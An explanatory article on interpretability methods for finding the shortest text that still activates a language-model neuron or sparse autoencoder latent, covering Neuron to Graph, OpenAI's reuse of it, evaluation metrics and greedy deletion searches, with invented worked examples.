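# Finding the shortest text that still activates a neuron in a language model

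## What is a minimal activating context?

A minimal activating context is a short text, cut down from a longer one, that still strongly activates a chosen unit in a language model but would stop doing so if any one more word were removed. The idea belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute. Interpretability researchers usually study a unit by reading the passages that activate it most. Those passages show where the unit responded, but not which earlier words caused the response. To find out, researchers delete or replace words, run the model again, and check whether the unit still responds.

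### Tokens, neurons and latents

A language model works on tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of layers then updates these vectors in sequence. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has a feed-forward part and an attention part. According to *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), the feed-forward part processes features at a single position, while the attention part combines information from several positions. The vector at the word "charges" therefore contains nothing about the words "court" or "guilty" earlier in the sentence until attention adds that information. Each part adds its output to a running vector at its position, which researchers call the residual stream.

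A neuron here is one unit in a feed-forward layer. In the simplest designs, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector at a token's position, then applies a fixed non-linear function to get a single number, its activation. It does this at every token, so a 1,024-token passage gives 1,024 activations for each neuron, and for most neurons only a few of those are high. Even the small six-layer transformer studied in *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) has 3,072 neurons in each layer, or 18,432 in total.

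Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as a phrase in Dutch and another in English. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around this. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few active units out of a very large pool. Those units are called latents. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a standard version with two steps. An encoder computes each latent's activation from the model's vector h:

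f_i(h) = max(0, w_i · h + b_i)

A decoder then approximates h by summing one fixed direction for each latent, each multiplied by that latent's activation. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total latent activation, and the second penalty pushes most latents to zero at any given token. The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active per token on average. Autoencoders for smaller models have fewer latents. The GPT-2 autoencoders in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) have about 32,000 for a vector of 768 numbers.

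The same deletions and measurements can be used to shorten a text for a neuron or a latent, because both yield one number per token and depend on the text only through the model's internal state.

### Why the passage alone is hard to read

The usual starting point is a maximally activating example, a passage from a large corpus where the neuron or latent reaches one of its highest activations. The pivot token is the token where the activation peaks.

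Half of the reading problem solves itself, because nothing after the pivot can matter. Most language models predict text from left to right, and during training they must not see the words they are supposed to predict. Their designers enforce this with a mask on attention, a lower-triangular one in the terms of *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026), which blocks every position from drawing on later positions. The consequence carries through the whole stack. In the first layer, the vector at position p can only draw on tokens 1 to p. In the second layer it draws on first-layer vectors at positions 1 to p, and each of those depended only on tokens at or before its own position. The same step repeats at every further layer, and feed-forward layers never look sideways at all. So the activation at the pivot is a function of the pivot and what precedes it, and Foote, Nanda and colleagues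 (2023), in *N2G*, their first paper on the same tool, simply discard the text that follows. (This would be a mistake with a model such as BERT, where attention runs in both directions.)

The remaining text can still be long. Foote and colleagues took their passages from Neuroscope, a public database of the 20 training-data passages that activate each neuron most strongly. Each passage is 1,024 tokens long, so if the pivot is near the end, any of about a thousand earlier tokens could have caused the response. For all 18,432 neurons, the database has 368,640 passages, or about 377 million tokens counting repeats, which is too much for anyone to read. Foote and colleagues note that searching the passages for context words is also useless because they contain so much unimportant text.

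Besides being long, passages that activate a neuron often contain many related words. Twenty passages about trials are likely to include most of the words "court", "judge", "guilty" and "fraud", so a reader who looks for what the passages have in common will find the theme of trials even if the neuron depends on only one of those words. Showing a shorter stretch of text helps somewhat. One automatic explainer on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing neurons and latents, uses 24 tokens around the highest activation. But a fixed window isn't chosen according to what the neuron responds to, so it can include twenty tokens that don't affect the activation and leave out the one, sixty tokens back, that caused it.

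### The formal problem

Let x be the text up to and including the pivot p, and let a(x) be the activation at p when the model processes all of it. Let S be a set of tokens before the pivot. Write x_S for the text restricted to S, in which the tokens in S and the pivot stay and every other earlier token goes. The task is to find a small S such that

a(x_S) ≥ t · a(x)

The retention threshold t is the share of the original activation that the shortened text must keep. Any S that passes the test is a sufficient context. The full text is always sufficient for any t up to 1, so the question is how much shorter S can be. The tokens in S need not be adjacent.

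*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) had posed nearly the same problem for whole classifiers: find a smallest S with f(x_S) ≥ τ, where f might be the predicted probability of a class and τ the cut-off at which the classifier assigns it. Classifiers have this cut-off because somebody has to decide when to act on their output, but there is no equivalent for a neuron. Two neurons in the same layer may also peak at quite different values, so a share of the original activation is the natural substitute.

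In this example, the text is "court guilty of fraud charges", each word is one token, and "charges" is the pivot. An invented neuron has activation 4.0 at the pivot if "court" stays in the text, or if "guilty" and "fraud" both stay, and 0.5 otherwise. With t = 0.5, a context has to reach an activation of 2.0.

| Earlier words that stay | Activation at "charges" | Sufficient at t = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
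| court, guilty, of, fraud (the full text) | 4.0 | yes |
| guilty, of, fraud | 4.0 | yes |
| court, of, fraud | 4.0 | yes |
| court, guilty, fraud | 4.0 | yes |
| court, guilty, of | 4.0 | yes |
| guilty, fraud | 4.0 | yes |
| court | 4.0 | yes |
| guilty | 0.5 | no |
| fraud | 0.5 | no |
| none | 0.5 | no |

The four earlier words have sixteen subsets, ten of which are sufficient to activate the neuron. Only two of the ten, {court} and {guilty, fraud}, stop being sufficient if any one word is removed, so these two are the minimal contexts.

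### How the answer depends on the threshold and the removal rule

For the invented neuron, any t above 0.125 and up to 1 gives the same two minimal contexts, because the response is all or nothing. At t = 0.1 the threshold drops to 0.4, the pivot passes with no context at all, and the neuron looks like a detector for the bare word "charges". The choice of t matters more when the response is graded. Suppose the rule changes so that "court" without the other pair gives 2.5 instead of 4.0. At t = 0.5 there are still two minimal contexts, but at t = 0.75, where the threshold is 3.0, {court} fails and only {guilty, fraud} is left, though neither answer is wrong. One half is a common choice, which Foote and colleagues made on empirical rather than theoretical grounds.

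The removal rule is the less obvious choice. "Every other token goes" leaves open what the model receives in its place. One can cut the token out so that the text closes up, put a mask or padding token where it stood, hide it from attention, or write in a different word. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) fits 26 existing explanation methods into one scheme with three choices, and the way a method removes features is the first. (The others are which behaviour of the model it examines and how it summarises each feature's influence.)

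Whether dropped words leave blanks or vanish can change which contexts are minimal. Suppose another invented neuron follows the original rule, except that its activation is 0.5 if "court" comes immediately before "charges". If dropped words leave blanks, {court} is still sufficient, because three blanks separate the two words. If dropped words vanish, {court} becomes "court charges" and is no longer sufficient. The minimal contexts are then {court, guilty}, {court, of}, {court, fraud} and {guilty, fraud}. The word "of" is in a minimal context only because it separates "court" from "charges", but a researcher might well include it in the explanation of the neuron.

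*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts earlier work on classifiers by what replaces the removed parts of the input. A baseline test uses one fixed value, such as a mask token. A probabilistic test draws replacements from some distribution and requires the prediction to hold with high probability. A robust test requires it to hold for every replacement within a chosen range. For the invented neuron with its original rule, the baseline and robust tests agree on {court} and {guilty, fraud}, provided the baseline is a neutral blank. The probabilistic test can give a different result. If a language model fills the gap between "guilty" and "charges", it may well put "fraud" back most of the time, and {guilty} will then pass because of a word the experimenter thought was gone.

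Different rules for replacing a dropped input sometimes give similar results. Carter and colleagues found that replacing an input with its average value changed their classifiers' predictions about as much as replacing it with a value sampled from the data. They avoided filling with zeros because it changed the predictions more. This suggests that the choice between the first two rules mattered little for the networks they tested, but the result does not carry over to cutting words out of a sentence, which also changes the position of every later word.

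### Sufficient, necessary, minimal, smallest

A sufficient context is enough to keep the response, but the words in it may not be necessary. A word is necessary if removing it from the full text brings the activation below the threshold. For the invented neuron, no single word is necessary. If "court" is removed, "guilty" and "fraud" keep the activation at 4.0, and if "guilty" or "fraud" is removed, "court" keeps it there. Removing "of" has no effect in any case. A researcher who tested importance by dropping one word at a time would therefore score all four words at zero, even though removing all four lowers the activation from 4.0 to 0.5. Keeping one word at a time would find "court" but miss the pair "guilty" and "fraud".

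*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) covers contrastive reasons as well as sufficient ones. A contrastive reason is a set of inputs whose change can alter a prediction. If the change is deletion, the invented neuron's minimal contrastive sets are {court, guilty} and {court, fraud}. Each set must include one word from each minimal context, because any minimal context left intact would still activate the neuron. A claim such as "this neuron depends on the word court" is therefore ambiguous, since it could be about which words are enough to activate the neuron or about which deletions stop it from activating.

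A minimal context is not always the smallest. Here {guilty, fraud} is minimal, but the smallest context is {court}, with one word. Bassan, Huang and Katz illustrate the distinction with the same logical form, x₁ or (x₂ and x₃). A search that returns only one of these contexts misses the other way of activating the neuron. The number of minimal contexts depends on the neuron. If a neuron fired whenever at least 11 of 21 particular words were present, a text containing all 21 would have 352,716 minimal contexts, all of which would also be smallest contexts.

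A context can be called minimal if no single token can be removed, or if no smaller subset of its tokens is sufficient. The first condition takes less computation to check, but the two are equivalent only if adding words never lowers the activation below the threshold. For example, a neuron might fire at the pivot when the quotation marks before it are balanced. Its activation would be high with one opening and one closing mark, low with either mark alone, and high with neither. The pair of marks would then meet the first condition, even though the empty context is sufficient. Carter and colleagues state the second, stronger condition as their goal, but they prove only that their search meets the first, with features in place of tokens.

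Checking every subset is infeasible, because the 1,023 tokens before the pivot have about 10³⁰⁸ subsets, and no known shortcut is reliable in general. Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that finding a smallest sufficient set for a classifier made of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) is NP-complete even under the baseline rule, the easiest of the three to check. They also proved that guaranteeing an answer much better than the trivial one, in the worst case, is NP-hard. These results are about classifiers, but a threshold on a neuron's activation turns the neuron into a yes-or-no classifier. A particular neuron can still be easy, as the one above is, but because of this hardness practical methods are heuristics and don't guarantee that the text they find is the shortest.

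### From word omission to single neurons

Methods for finding which words matter were applied to a network's overall state or final decision before they were applied to single neurons in language models. In 2016 Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, measured a word's importance by omitting it and computing how far the network's final state moved, for instance between "the black dog is running" and "the dog is running". They also listed the word sequences that most activated single hidden units, but applied the omission test only to the whole state. The same year Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from the input of sentiment classifiers and searched for the fewest words whose removal flips the decision, later called a contrastive set. Two papers from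 2018 studied the input that remains after words are removed. Feng, Wallace and colleagues, in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the model's prediction holds. Carter and colleagues introduced sufficient input subsets, small sets of inputs that are enough on their own to keep a classifier above its cut-off. In 2023 Foote and colleagues instead measured the activation of a single neuron at a single token, the pivot. For every neuron in their six-layer model, they took the passages that activated it most and pruned them to the context before the pivot that kept half of that activation.

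## How does Neuron to Graph shorten a text?

Foote and colleagues used Neuron to Graph (N2G) to prune passages for single neurons. The tool takes a neuron and some of the passages that activate it most, shortens each passage, identifies which remaining words matter, and combines the results into one set of patterns. A program can then use these patterns to predict where the neuron will activate in new text, so researchers can check the predictions against the neuron's actual activations.

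### Adding words leftwards from the pivot

N2G first runs a whole passage through the model to find the pivot, then runs the pivot alone. If the pivot's activation is less than half its value in the full passage, N2G puts back the token immediately to the left and runs the model again. It keeps adding tokens to the left, one at a time, until the activation reaches half that value.

Under its original rule, the invented "charges" neuron from earlier needs either "court" or both "guilty" and "fraud". Its activation in the full text, "court guilty of fraud charges", is 4.0, so the target is 2.0.

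| Text given to the model | Activation at "charges" | Reaches 2.0? |
|---|---|---|
| charges | 0.5 | no |
| fraud charges | 0.5 | no |
| of fraud charges | 0.5 | no |
| guilty of fraud charges | 4.0 | yes, so the search stops |

The result is "guilty of fraud charges". It includes "of", which has no effect on this neuron, and the search ended one word before reaching "court". Someone who saw only the shortened text would not learn that "court" was also enough.

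The procedure always finds the shortest contiguous stretch ending at the pivot that passes the test, because it tries every such stretch in order of length. The leftmost word is always necessary within that stretch, since the stretch failed the test without it. The words between it and the pivot may not be. If a neuron depends only on the pivot and one word sixty tokens back, N2G returns 61 tokens, 59 of them unnecessary. Foote and colleagues call the result a minimal subsequence, but it is not always a minimal context in the sense of the previous section, or the smallest one. For the "charges" neuron, N2G keeps three earlier words when one would have been enough.

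The direction of the search can also change the length of the result. Suppose a neuron passes the test with a stretch of four tokens, fails with five to nine, and passes again with ten or more. Growing the text from the pivot gives four tokens, while cutting the full passage from the left end and stopping just before the first failure gives ten.

In exchange for these weaknesses, the step takes little compute. It tests at most 1,024 shortened texts for a 1,024-token passage, and only a handful if the neuron depends on nearby words. The shortened text is also an unbroken piece of the original, although it may begin mid-sentence.

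### Scoring the words that remain

The next step looks for idle words inside the shortened text. N2G replaces one token at a time with a special padding token and measures the activation again. The importance of token k for the pivot is

importance(k) = 1 − a_masked / a

where a is the activation at the pivot in the shortened text, and a_masked is the activation there once token k is masked. A score of 0 means that masking the token made no difference, and a score near 1 means that the activation almost disappeared. The score is negative if masking raises the activation. This is the formula in the first paper by Foote and colleagues. The equation printed in the second has the fraction upside down, though the accompanying description agrees with the first.

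In "guilty of fraud charges", masking "guilty" lowers the activation from 4.0 to 0.5, for an importance of 0.875. "Fraud" has the same score and "of" has 0. In the full text, "guilty" and "fraud" would have scored 0 as well, because "court" would have kept the activation up. By cutting off "court", the leftward step has made their scores informative. (A padding token can disturb the model in its own right, and the score then wrongly credits the missing word with the change.)

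N2G can still miss words that matter when the shortened text contains redundant ones. Suppose a different neuron activates at "charges" when "guilty" is present together with either "fraud" or "theft". In "guilty of fraud and theft charges", the leftward step has to go back to "guilty". Masking either "fraud" or "theft" leaves the other to keep the activation up, so both score 0. N2G would then treat "guilty" as the only context that matters and wrongly predict that the neuron activates on "guilty on all the other charges". Masking all the low-scoring words together would reveal the mistake, but N2G scores them one at a time.

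The cut-off for importance is another source of error. In their first paper, Foote and colleagues found that 0.75 worked well, so a token counts as important only if masking it removes at least three quarters of the activation. That is stricter than the test used to shorten the text. If masking a word takes the activation from 4.0 to 1.5, the text falls below the half-activation target. But the word's importance is only 0.625, so N2G treats it as replaceable by any other word.

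### Trying other words in their place

Ten passages will contain only some of the words to which a neuron responds. To find more, N2G masks each important word in turn and uses a second model to suggest replacements. The first version of N2G used BERT, and the second used DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT that runs 60% faster with similar performance. Both models learned to fill gaps in text using the words on either side, so a suggestion for the first word of "___ of fraud charges" can depend on all the words after it.

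In the first paper, N2G takes the few most likely suggestions and drops any with a probability below a set level. In the second paper, it also runs each new text through the original model and keeps the text only if the activation at the pivot is at least half its value in the shortened text. Suppose DistilBERT suggests "convicted", "accused" and "cleared" in place of "guilty", and the neuron's activations are 3.6, 3.0 and 0.5. The first two are above the target of 2.0, so N2G adds those texts to the collection.

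The second half-activation test uses the shortened text's activation as its baseline rather than the full passage's, so losses can add up. If the original activation was 4.0 and the shortened text reached 2.2, a substitute that reaches 1.1 will pass, even though 1.1 is little more than a quarter of the original activation.

Because the helper model proposes words that are likely in context, the new texts stay fairly close to ordinary language. But this also means N2G doesn't try unlikely words, even if the neuron would respond to them. N2G also changes only one word at a time, and in the second paper it replaces only words before the pivot. If a neuron responds to "counts" as well as "charges", N2G can detect this only from a passage that contains "counts".

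### Storing the patterns in a prefix tree

N2G turns each surviving text into a path that runs backwards from the pivot. It keeps the important words and replaces each unimportant one with a wildcard that matches any single token. For example, "Guilty of fraud charges" becomes "charges", "fraud", any token, "guilty".

N2G stores the paths in a prefix tree (or trie), where sequences that begin the same way share a branch. At the end of each path, it records a normalised activation, which is the activation for that text divided by the neuron's highest activation in the training data. If the "charges" neuron's highest activation is 5.0, the path ending in "guilty" gets 4.0 / 5.0 = 0.80.

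A second passage can supply what the first one missed. From "the court dropped the charges", the leftward step returns "court dropped the charges", in which only "court" is important. With the two substitutes from above, the tree now looks like this:

```
charges
├── fraud
│   └── any token
│       ├── guilty      0.80
│       ├── convicted   0.72
│       └── accused     0.60
└── any token
    └── any token
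        └── court       0.80
```

To predict activations on new text, a program looks for each token at the top of the tree. If the token is there, the program steps back through the preceding words while moving down the tree. It returns the recorded value if it reaches the end of a path, and 0 if it doesn't. Several paths may match, in which case the first paper takes the value from the longest path and the second takes the highest value. For "convicted of fraud charges", the prediction is 0.72.

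Each wildcard matches exactly one token, so the tree is sensitive to distance. It matches "The court heard the charges", where two tokens separate "court" from "charges", but not "The court heard all the charges", where three do, even though the invented neuron responds to "court" at any distance. The tree needs a separate path for each spacing, which requires passages that contain that spacing.

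The graph that N2G draws for human readers is less specific than the tree it uses to make predictions. The graph leaves out the wildcards and merges identical words at the same depth. It shows activating tokens in red and context words in blue. In this example, it shows that "court" leads to "charges" but not the gap between them. Readers may therefore infer a more general rule than the tree's, and in this case a more accurate one.

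### How well the patterns predict a neuron

Foote and colleagues tested N2G on every neuron of their six-layer model. The model uses an activation function called SoLU, which discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once, so that more of them respond to a single feature. This makes the test favourable to N2G, and they expected it to capture less of the behaviour of neurons in more typical models. Building every graph took about 48 hours on one Tesla T4, a modest graphics processor, or a little over nine seconds per neuron.

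For each neuron, Neuron to Graph split the top 20 passages at random, built the patterns from ten and tested them on the other ten. It counted the neuron as firing at a token if the neuron's normalised activation was above 0.5, and checked whether the patterns predicted the same firings.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on explanations of latents, treats an explanation as a classifier, and the two usual measures for classifiers apply here as well. Recall is the share of real firings that the patterns predicted. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real. A pattern that matches every "charges" would have perfect recall for those firings, but poor precision if the neuron usually ignores the word. F1 combines the two:

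F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Foote and colleagues calculated F1 for each neuron and then averaged the scores, so the average F1 in the table below is lower than the F1 calculated from the average precision and recall.

"Neuron to Graph" compares N2G with two simple lookup tables built from the same ten passages. Token lookup stores the highest activation for each token and ignores context. Five-token lookup also stores the five tokens before each one, and predicts that the neuron will fire only if all of them recur.

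| Layer | N2G precision | N2G recall | N2G F1 | Token lookup F1 | Five-token lookup F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

N2G has a higher F1 than both baselines in every layer. In layer 0, the token lookup baseline has a recall of 0.89 but a precision of 0.45, because it predicts that the neuron will fire wherever a familiar token appears. The five-token lookup baseline has a precision of 0.97 but a recall of 0.13, because exact five-token sequences seldom repeat. N2G comes close to the recall of token lookup with much better precision, as one would hope from a method meant to keep only the context that matters.

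The decline with depth is mostly a loss of precision. Between the first layer and the last, N2G's recall drops by 0.16 and its precision by 0.29. For the average neuron in layer 5, more than half of the predicted firings are false alarms. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to more complex behaviour in later layers, where neurons tend to need more context and respond to more abstract concepts. They also suggest that the graphs generalise too far. The "fraud" and "theft" example shows one way this could happen, though we can't tell from the published scores how often redundancy is the cause.

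An earlier test in their first paper, on 50 random neurons per layer, gave slightly better figures, with F1 falling from 0.74 to 0.42. For tokens where the neuron did not fire, precision and recall were 0.99 or 1.0. These scores are not very informative, because neurons fire on very few tokens, so a program that never predicted a firing would do about as well.

### What the test leaves out

A more serious limitation is that both halves of the data come from the 20 passages that activate the neuron most. Good scores show that patterns from some of these passages carry over to others like them. They don't measure how well the patterns work on ordinary text, where the scores could be very different.

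Suppose a set of patterns raises one false alarm per 10,000 tokens and never misses a real firing. In ten test passages totaling about 10,000 tokens, a neuron might fire 20 times, so precision is 20 / 21, or about 0.95. If the same neuron fires once per million tokens of ordinary text, the same false alarm rate gives 100 false alarms for each real firing, and precision falls to about 0.01. False alarms may well be less frequent in ordinary text, which has fewer words related to the trigger, but the test on top passages doesn't measure how frequent they are there.

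Weaker and rarer responses are also missing. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) collected a broader set of examples for neurons in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. He kept the first 100 examples that reached at least 75% of a neuron's highest known activation, rather than the 100 highest. For one neuron, examples of the main behaviour outnumbered examples of a second behaviour by almost 50 to 1. Ten examples drawn at random from such a mixture would miss the second behaviour about 82% of the time. Foote's website for browsing these examples uses N2G's importance scores to show which tokens mattered, so other researchers can use that step of the method without the tree.

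Garde, Kran and Barez (2023), in *DeepDecipher*, had already put the graphs for the six-layer model on a public website, with a search function and a measure of similarity between neurons. They too warn that a neuron's behaviour on its top examples may not represent its behaviour in general. This limits what their search results can show. A search for "hello" found seven neurons and a search for "hola" found none, which they connect with the filtering of the training data for English. But the search only looks through the graphs, so it could miss a neuron that responds to "hola" if the word was not in any of the passages used to build that neuron's graph.

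### OpenAI's version for sparse autoencoder latents

The most prominent reuse of N2G came from OpenAI. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 16 million latents and wanted to know whether the latents had simple explanations. They worried about explanations that are too broad. For example, one latent activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "all instances of stop" scored highly under an automated method from Bills and colleagues (2023), because that score depends mostly on recall. Measuring precision properly would have required GPT-4 to predict activations over a great deal of text, which would have been very expensive. They used N2G instead because its patterns, though far less expressive than English sentences, take very little compute to check against text.

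Gao and colleagues adapted the procedure. For each text that activates a latent, they use the same leftward search to find the shortest suffix that keeps at least half of the original activation. They then put a wildcard wherever a padding token can replace a word in the suffix. They also added a check in which they insert a padding token at the beginning, shifting every word by one position. If this changes the result, the explanation has to mention absolute position. They don't describe a step in which a language model suggests substitutes.

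They also replaced the top passages with up to 16 random cases in which the latent's activation was above zero, and drew another 16 to measure recall. Weak responses therefore count as much as strong ones, which removes one of the main objections to the 2023 test.

Gao and colleagues used the scores to compare two autoencoder designs, mainly on GPT-2 small. One was the standard ReLU design. The other, TopK, keeps only the k largest latents active at each token, so training needs no penalty on total activation. When the two had the same number of latents and similar numbers active, TopK's recall was more than 1.5 times as high and its precision was only slightly lower. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. Explanations also tended to improve when an autoencoder had more latents in total and fewer active at once.

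Scores varied widely between latents. For one that responds to words such as "pranks" and "Puns", the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For another, which activates inside strings of digits such as timestamps, precision was 0.06 and recall was 0.05. A low score may mean that the latent has no simple explanation, or that it has one that exact tokens and wildcards can't express. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that N2G is "only able to capture very simple patterns", so the scores are safer for comparing similar autoencoders than for deciding whether a particular latent is interpretable.

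High scores can also mislead. One of the autoencoders had 2,048 latents with 512 active at each token, so the average latent was active on a quarter of all tokens. Patterns that predict activity on nearly every token score well on such latents without explaining what activates them, because precision and recall depend only on whether a latent is active, not how strongly.

To deal with this, they tried a test that uses the predicted amounts. The patterns yield a simulated activation s for every latent at every token, and the autoencoder's decoder turns these into a vector that replaces the real one inside GPT-2 small. The worse the language model then predicts text, the more the patterns have missed. Before decoding, they rescale each latent's simulated values by a constant c. The best constant minimises the average squared error E[(a − cs)²], where a is the true activation. Setting the derivative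 with respect to c to zero gives

c = E[sa] / E[s²]

which is the factor they used. With these simulated latents, the model did better than with explanations that covered only pairs of adjacent tokens, and larger autoencoders with fewer active latents did better still.

### From 2025 onwards

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* scores explanations as Foote and colleagues do, treating each one as a yes-or-no prediction and reporting precision, recall and F1, but it derives its rules from the model's weights rather than from shortened texts. The rules apply to latents trained on the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small. For each latent, the test uses the 100 texts with the highest activations and 100 random texts with an activation of zero. Half of each set is used to build the rules and half to evaluate them. Rules that match too much lose precision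 on the zero-activation texts. However, these texts make up only half of the sample, a far smaller share than in ordinary text, so the warning about precision still applies.

Some of the rules in that study would be hard to express in N2G's tree. A rule such as "If ... then" allows any distance between the two words, but N2G needs a separate path for each distance. Other rules require a word to be absent, which the tree can't express because it lists only words that must be present. For example, one latent activates at the end of web addresses unless "twitter" appears in the text.

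Foote and colleagues recognised in 2023 that exact word matching was a weakness, and suggested extending the patterns to abstract concepts. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) pursued a similar aim with a different method in *Semantic Regexes*. Their pattern language can specify an exact string, any form of a word, or any member of a category, so one pattern can match a political title followed by a surname. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes the pattern after reading ten of a latent's top examples. The patterns were about as accurate as descriptions in ordinary English and generally shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for the two English methods tested. But GPT-4o-mini has to infer from the examples which words caused the activation, because Boggust and colleagues do not test this by deleting words.

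*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) presents a method that generates new texts meant to activate a chosen latent, instead of starting from corpus passages. A language model describes what the texts have in common. In a test on 512 latents, the generated texts activated most of them about as strongly as the best corpus passages did, and failed to activate 11%. A second language model judges the description by using it to pick out activating texts and tokens. Such descriptions can cover concepts that N2G can't. But the judge checks only whether a description fits the activations, and a description can fit well while naming words that aren't needed to activate the latent.

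## How can a search delete words anywhere in a text?

Neuron to Graph keeps every word between the pivot and the furthest word needed to activate the neuron, even if some of the words in between are unnecessary. A search that can delete words anywhere can remove those too. Such searches mostly come from research on classifiers and from software testing, where they check after each deletion whether the classifier still gives the same answer or the program still crashes. For a neuron, the search checks whether the activation still meets the retention threshold, which is one half in the examples below.

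### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest search goes through the earlier words once, in a fixed order. It removes each word, runs the model on what is left, and puts the word back if the activation falls below the threshold. This takes one model run per word, or 1,023 runs for a 1,024-token passage that ends at the pivot. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop as a standard way to explain a classifier's decision, except that a proof that the decision can't change replaces each model run.

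Here is the loop applied to "court guilty of fraud charges", with the invented neuron that needs either "court" or both "guilty" and "fraud". The activation has to reach 2.0.

| Order | Word removed | Earlier words left | Activation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | court | guilty, of, fraud | 4.0 | stays out |
| | guilty | of, fraud | 0.5 | goes back |
| | of | guilty, fraud | 4.0 | stays out |
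| | fraud | guilty | 0.5 | goes back |
| Right to left | fraud | court, guilty, of | 4.0 | stays out |
| | of | court, guilty | 4.0 | stays out |
| | guilty | court | 4.0 | stays out |
| | court | none | 0.5 | goes back |

The search ends at {guilty, fraud} when it runs left to right and at {court}, the smallest context, when it runs right to left. The results differ because either context is enough to activate the neuron. The search can therefore delete a word from either one, but doing so makes every word in the other necessary. In 8 of the 24 possible orders, the search tries deleting "court" before both "guilty" and "fraud" and ends at the pair. In the other 16, it ends at {court}. Ten random orders would find both contexts about 98% of the time, so checking whether a neuron has more than one takes little compute.

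The order of deletion also matters when adding a word can lower the activation. Suppose a neuron activates at "guilty" unless "not" comes before it, and "only" cancels the effect of "not". The neuron activates in "not only guilty", "only guilty" and "guilty", but not in "not guilty". Starting from "not only guilty", a search that deletes from the left removes "not", then "only", leaving "guilty". A search from the right first deletes "only", but has to restore it because the neuron doesn't activate in "not guilty". It then removes "not" and ends with "only guilty", so it needs a second pass to remove "only". Repeating passes until one removes nothing guarantees that no remaining word can be deleted on its own, but this can take up to n(n + 1)/2 model runs for n words.

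### When is a greedy search exact?

One pass is enough to reach a minimal context if adding words to a sufficient context never lowers the neuron's activation below the threshold, a property software engineers call monotonicity. A word that was necessary when the search tested it then stays necessary after the search deletes other words. Monotonicity rules out the "only guilty" mistake, but the search can still find two different answers for the "charges" neuron, whose response is monotone.

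Getting the same answer from every deletion order requires a second assumption, which Tao and Xue (2025) call unambiguity in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*. Under this assumption, if two sets of words are each sufficient, the words they share are sufficient too. When both assumptions hold, the words common to all sufficient contexts are themselves sufficient. They are therefore the only minimal context and the smallest sufficient one, and a single pass finds them in any order. The "charges" neuron violates unambiguity, because {court} and {guilty, fraud} are each sufficient but share no words, and the pivot alone gives only 0.5. Tao and Xue warn that these assumptions may also fail in their own setting, shrinking programs that trigger bugs.

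A different assumption allows for several minimal contexts and still lets a search find the smallest. Suppose each word contributes a fixed number of points, whatever the other words are, and the neuron passes the test if the total is high enough. Then the smallest context consists of just enough of the highest-scoring words to pass. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove the equivalent result for perceptrons, which are networks with no hidden layers.

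The "charges" neuron's pass-or-fail results fit this description. If "court" is worth 2 points, "guilty" and "fraud" 1 each and "of" 0, the sufficient contexts are exactly those that score at least 2. Deleting the lowest-scoring words first leaves {court}. But a researcher sees activations of 4.0 and 0.5, not the points, and most neurons may not have such points.

### Backward selection

Carter and colleagues' search for sufficient input subsets uses the model's output to decide which word to delete next. At each step it tries removing each remaining word on its own, then permanently removes the one whose absence leaves the output highest. Once no words are left, it puts them back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, and stops as soon as the output reaches the threshold.

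Deleting any single word from the resulting text would drop the neuron's output below the threshold. The search's last deletion did this, so the search put that word back. It had chosen the word because deleting it left the highest output, so deleting any other word instead would leave the output at least as low.

Backward selection deletes everything before rebuilding because the activation can fall below the threshold and then recover as more is deleted. In the earlier example, a neuron activates when quotation marks are balanced. Deleting only one mark lowers the activation, so a search that rejects any deletion that fails the test keeps both. Backward selection deletes one mark, then the other, and finds that the pivot alone is enough. It can still miss a smaller context, because it only examines the sets along its path and their immediate neighbours.

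Carter and colleagues also considered building the text from nothing by repeatedly adding the word that raises the activation most. They preferred deletion because it handles interactions between words better. For example, if neither "guilty" nor "fraud" raises the activation without the other, adding one word at a time gives no basis for choosing either. Deletion starts with both words in the text, so the activation falls when either is removed.

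With n words, backward selection takes n runs of the model for the first deletion, n − 1 for the next and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2. For 1,023 words that is 523,776 runs, although the model can process the runs for each deletion together.

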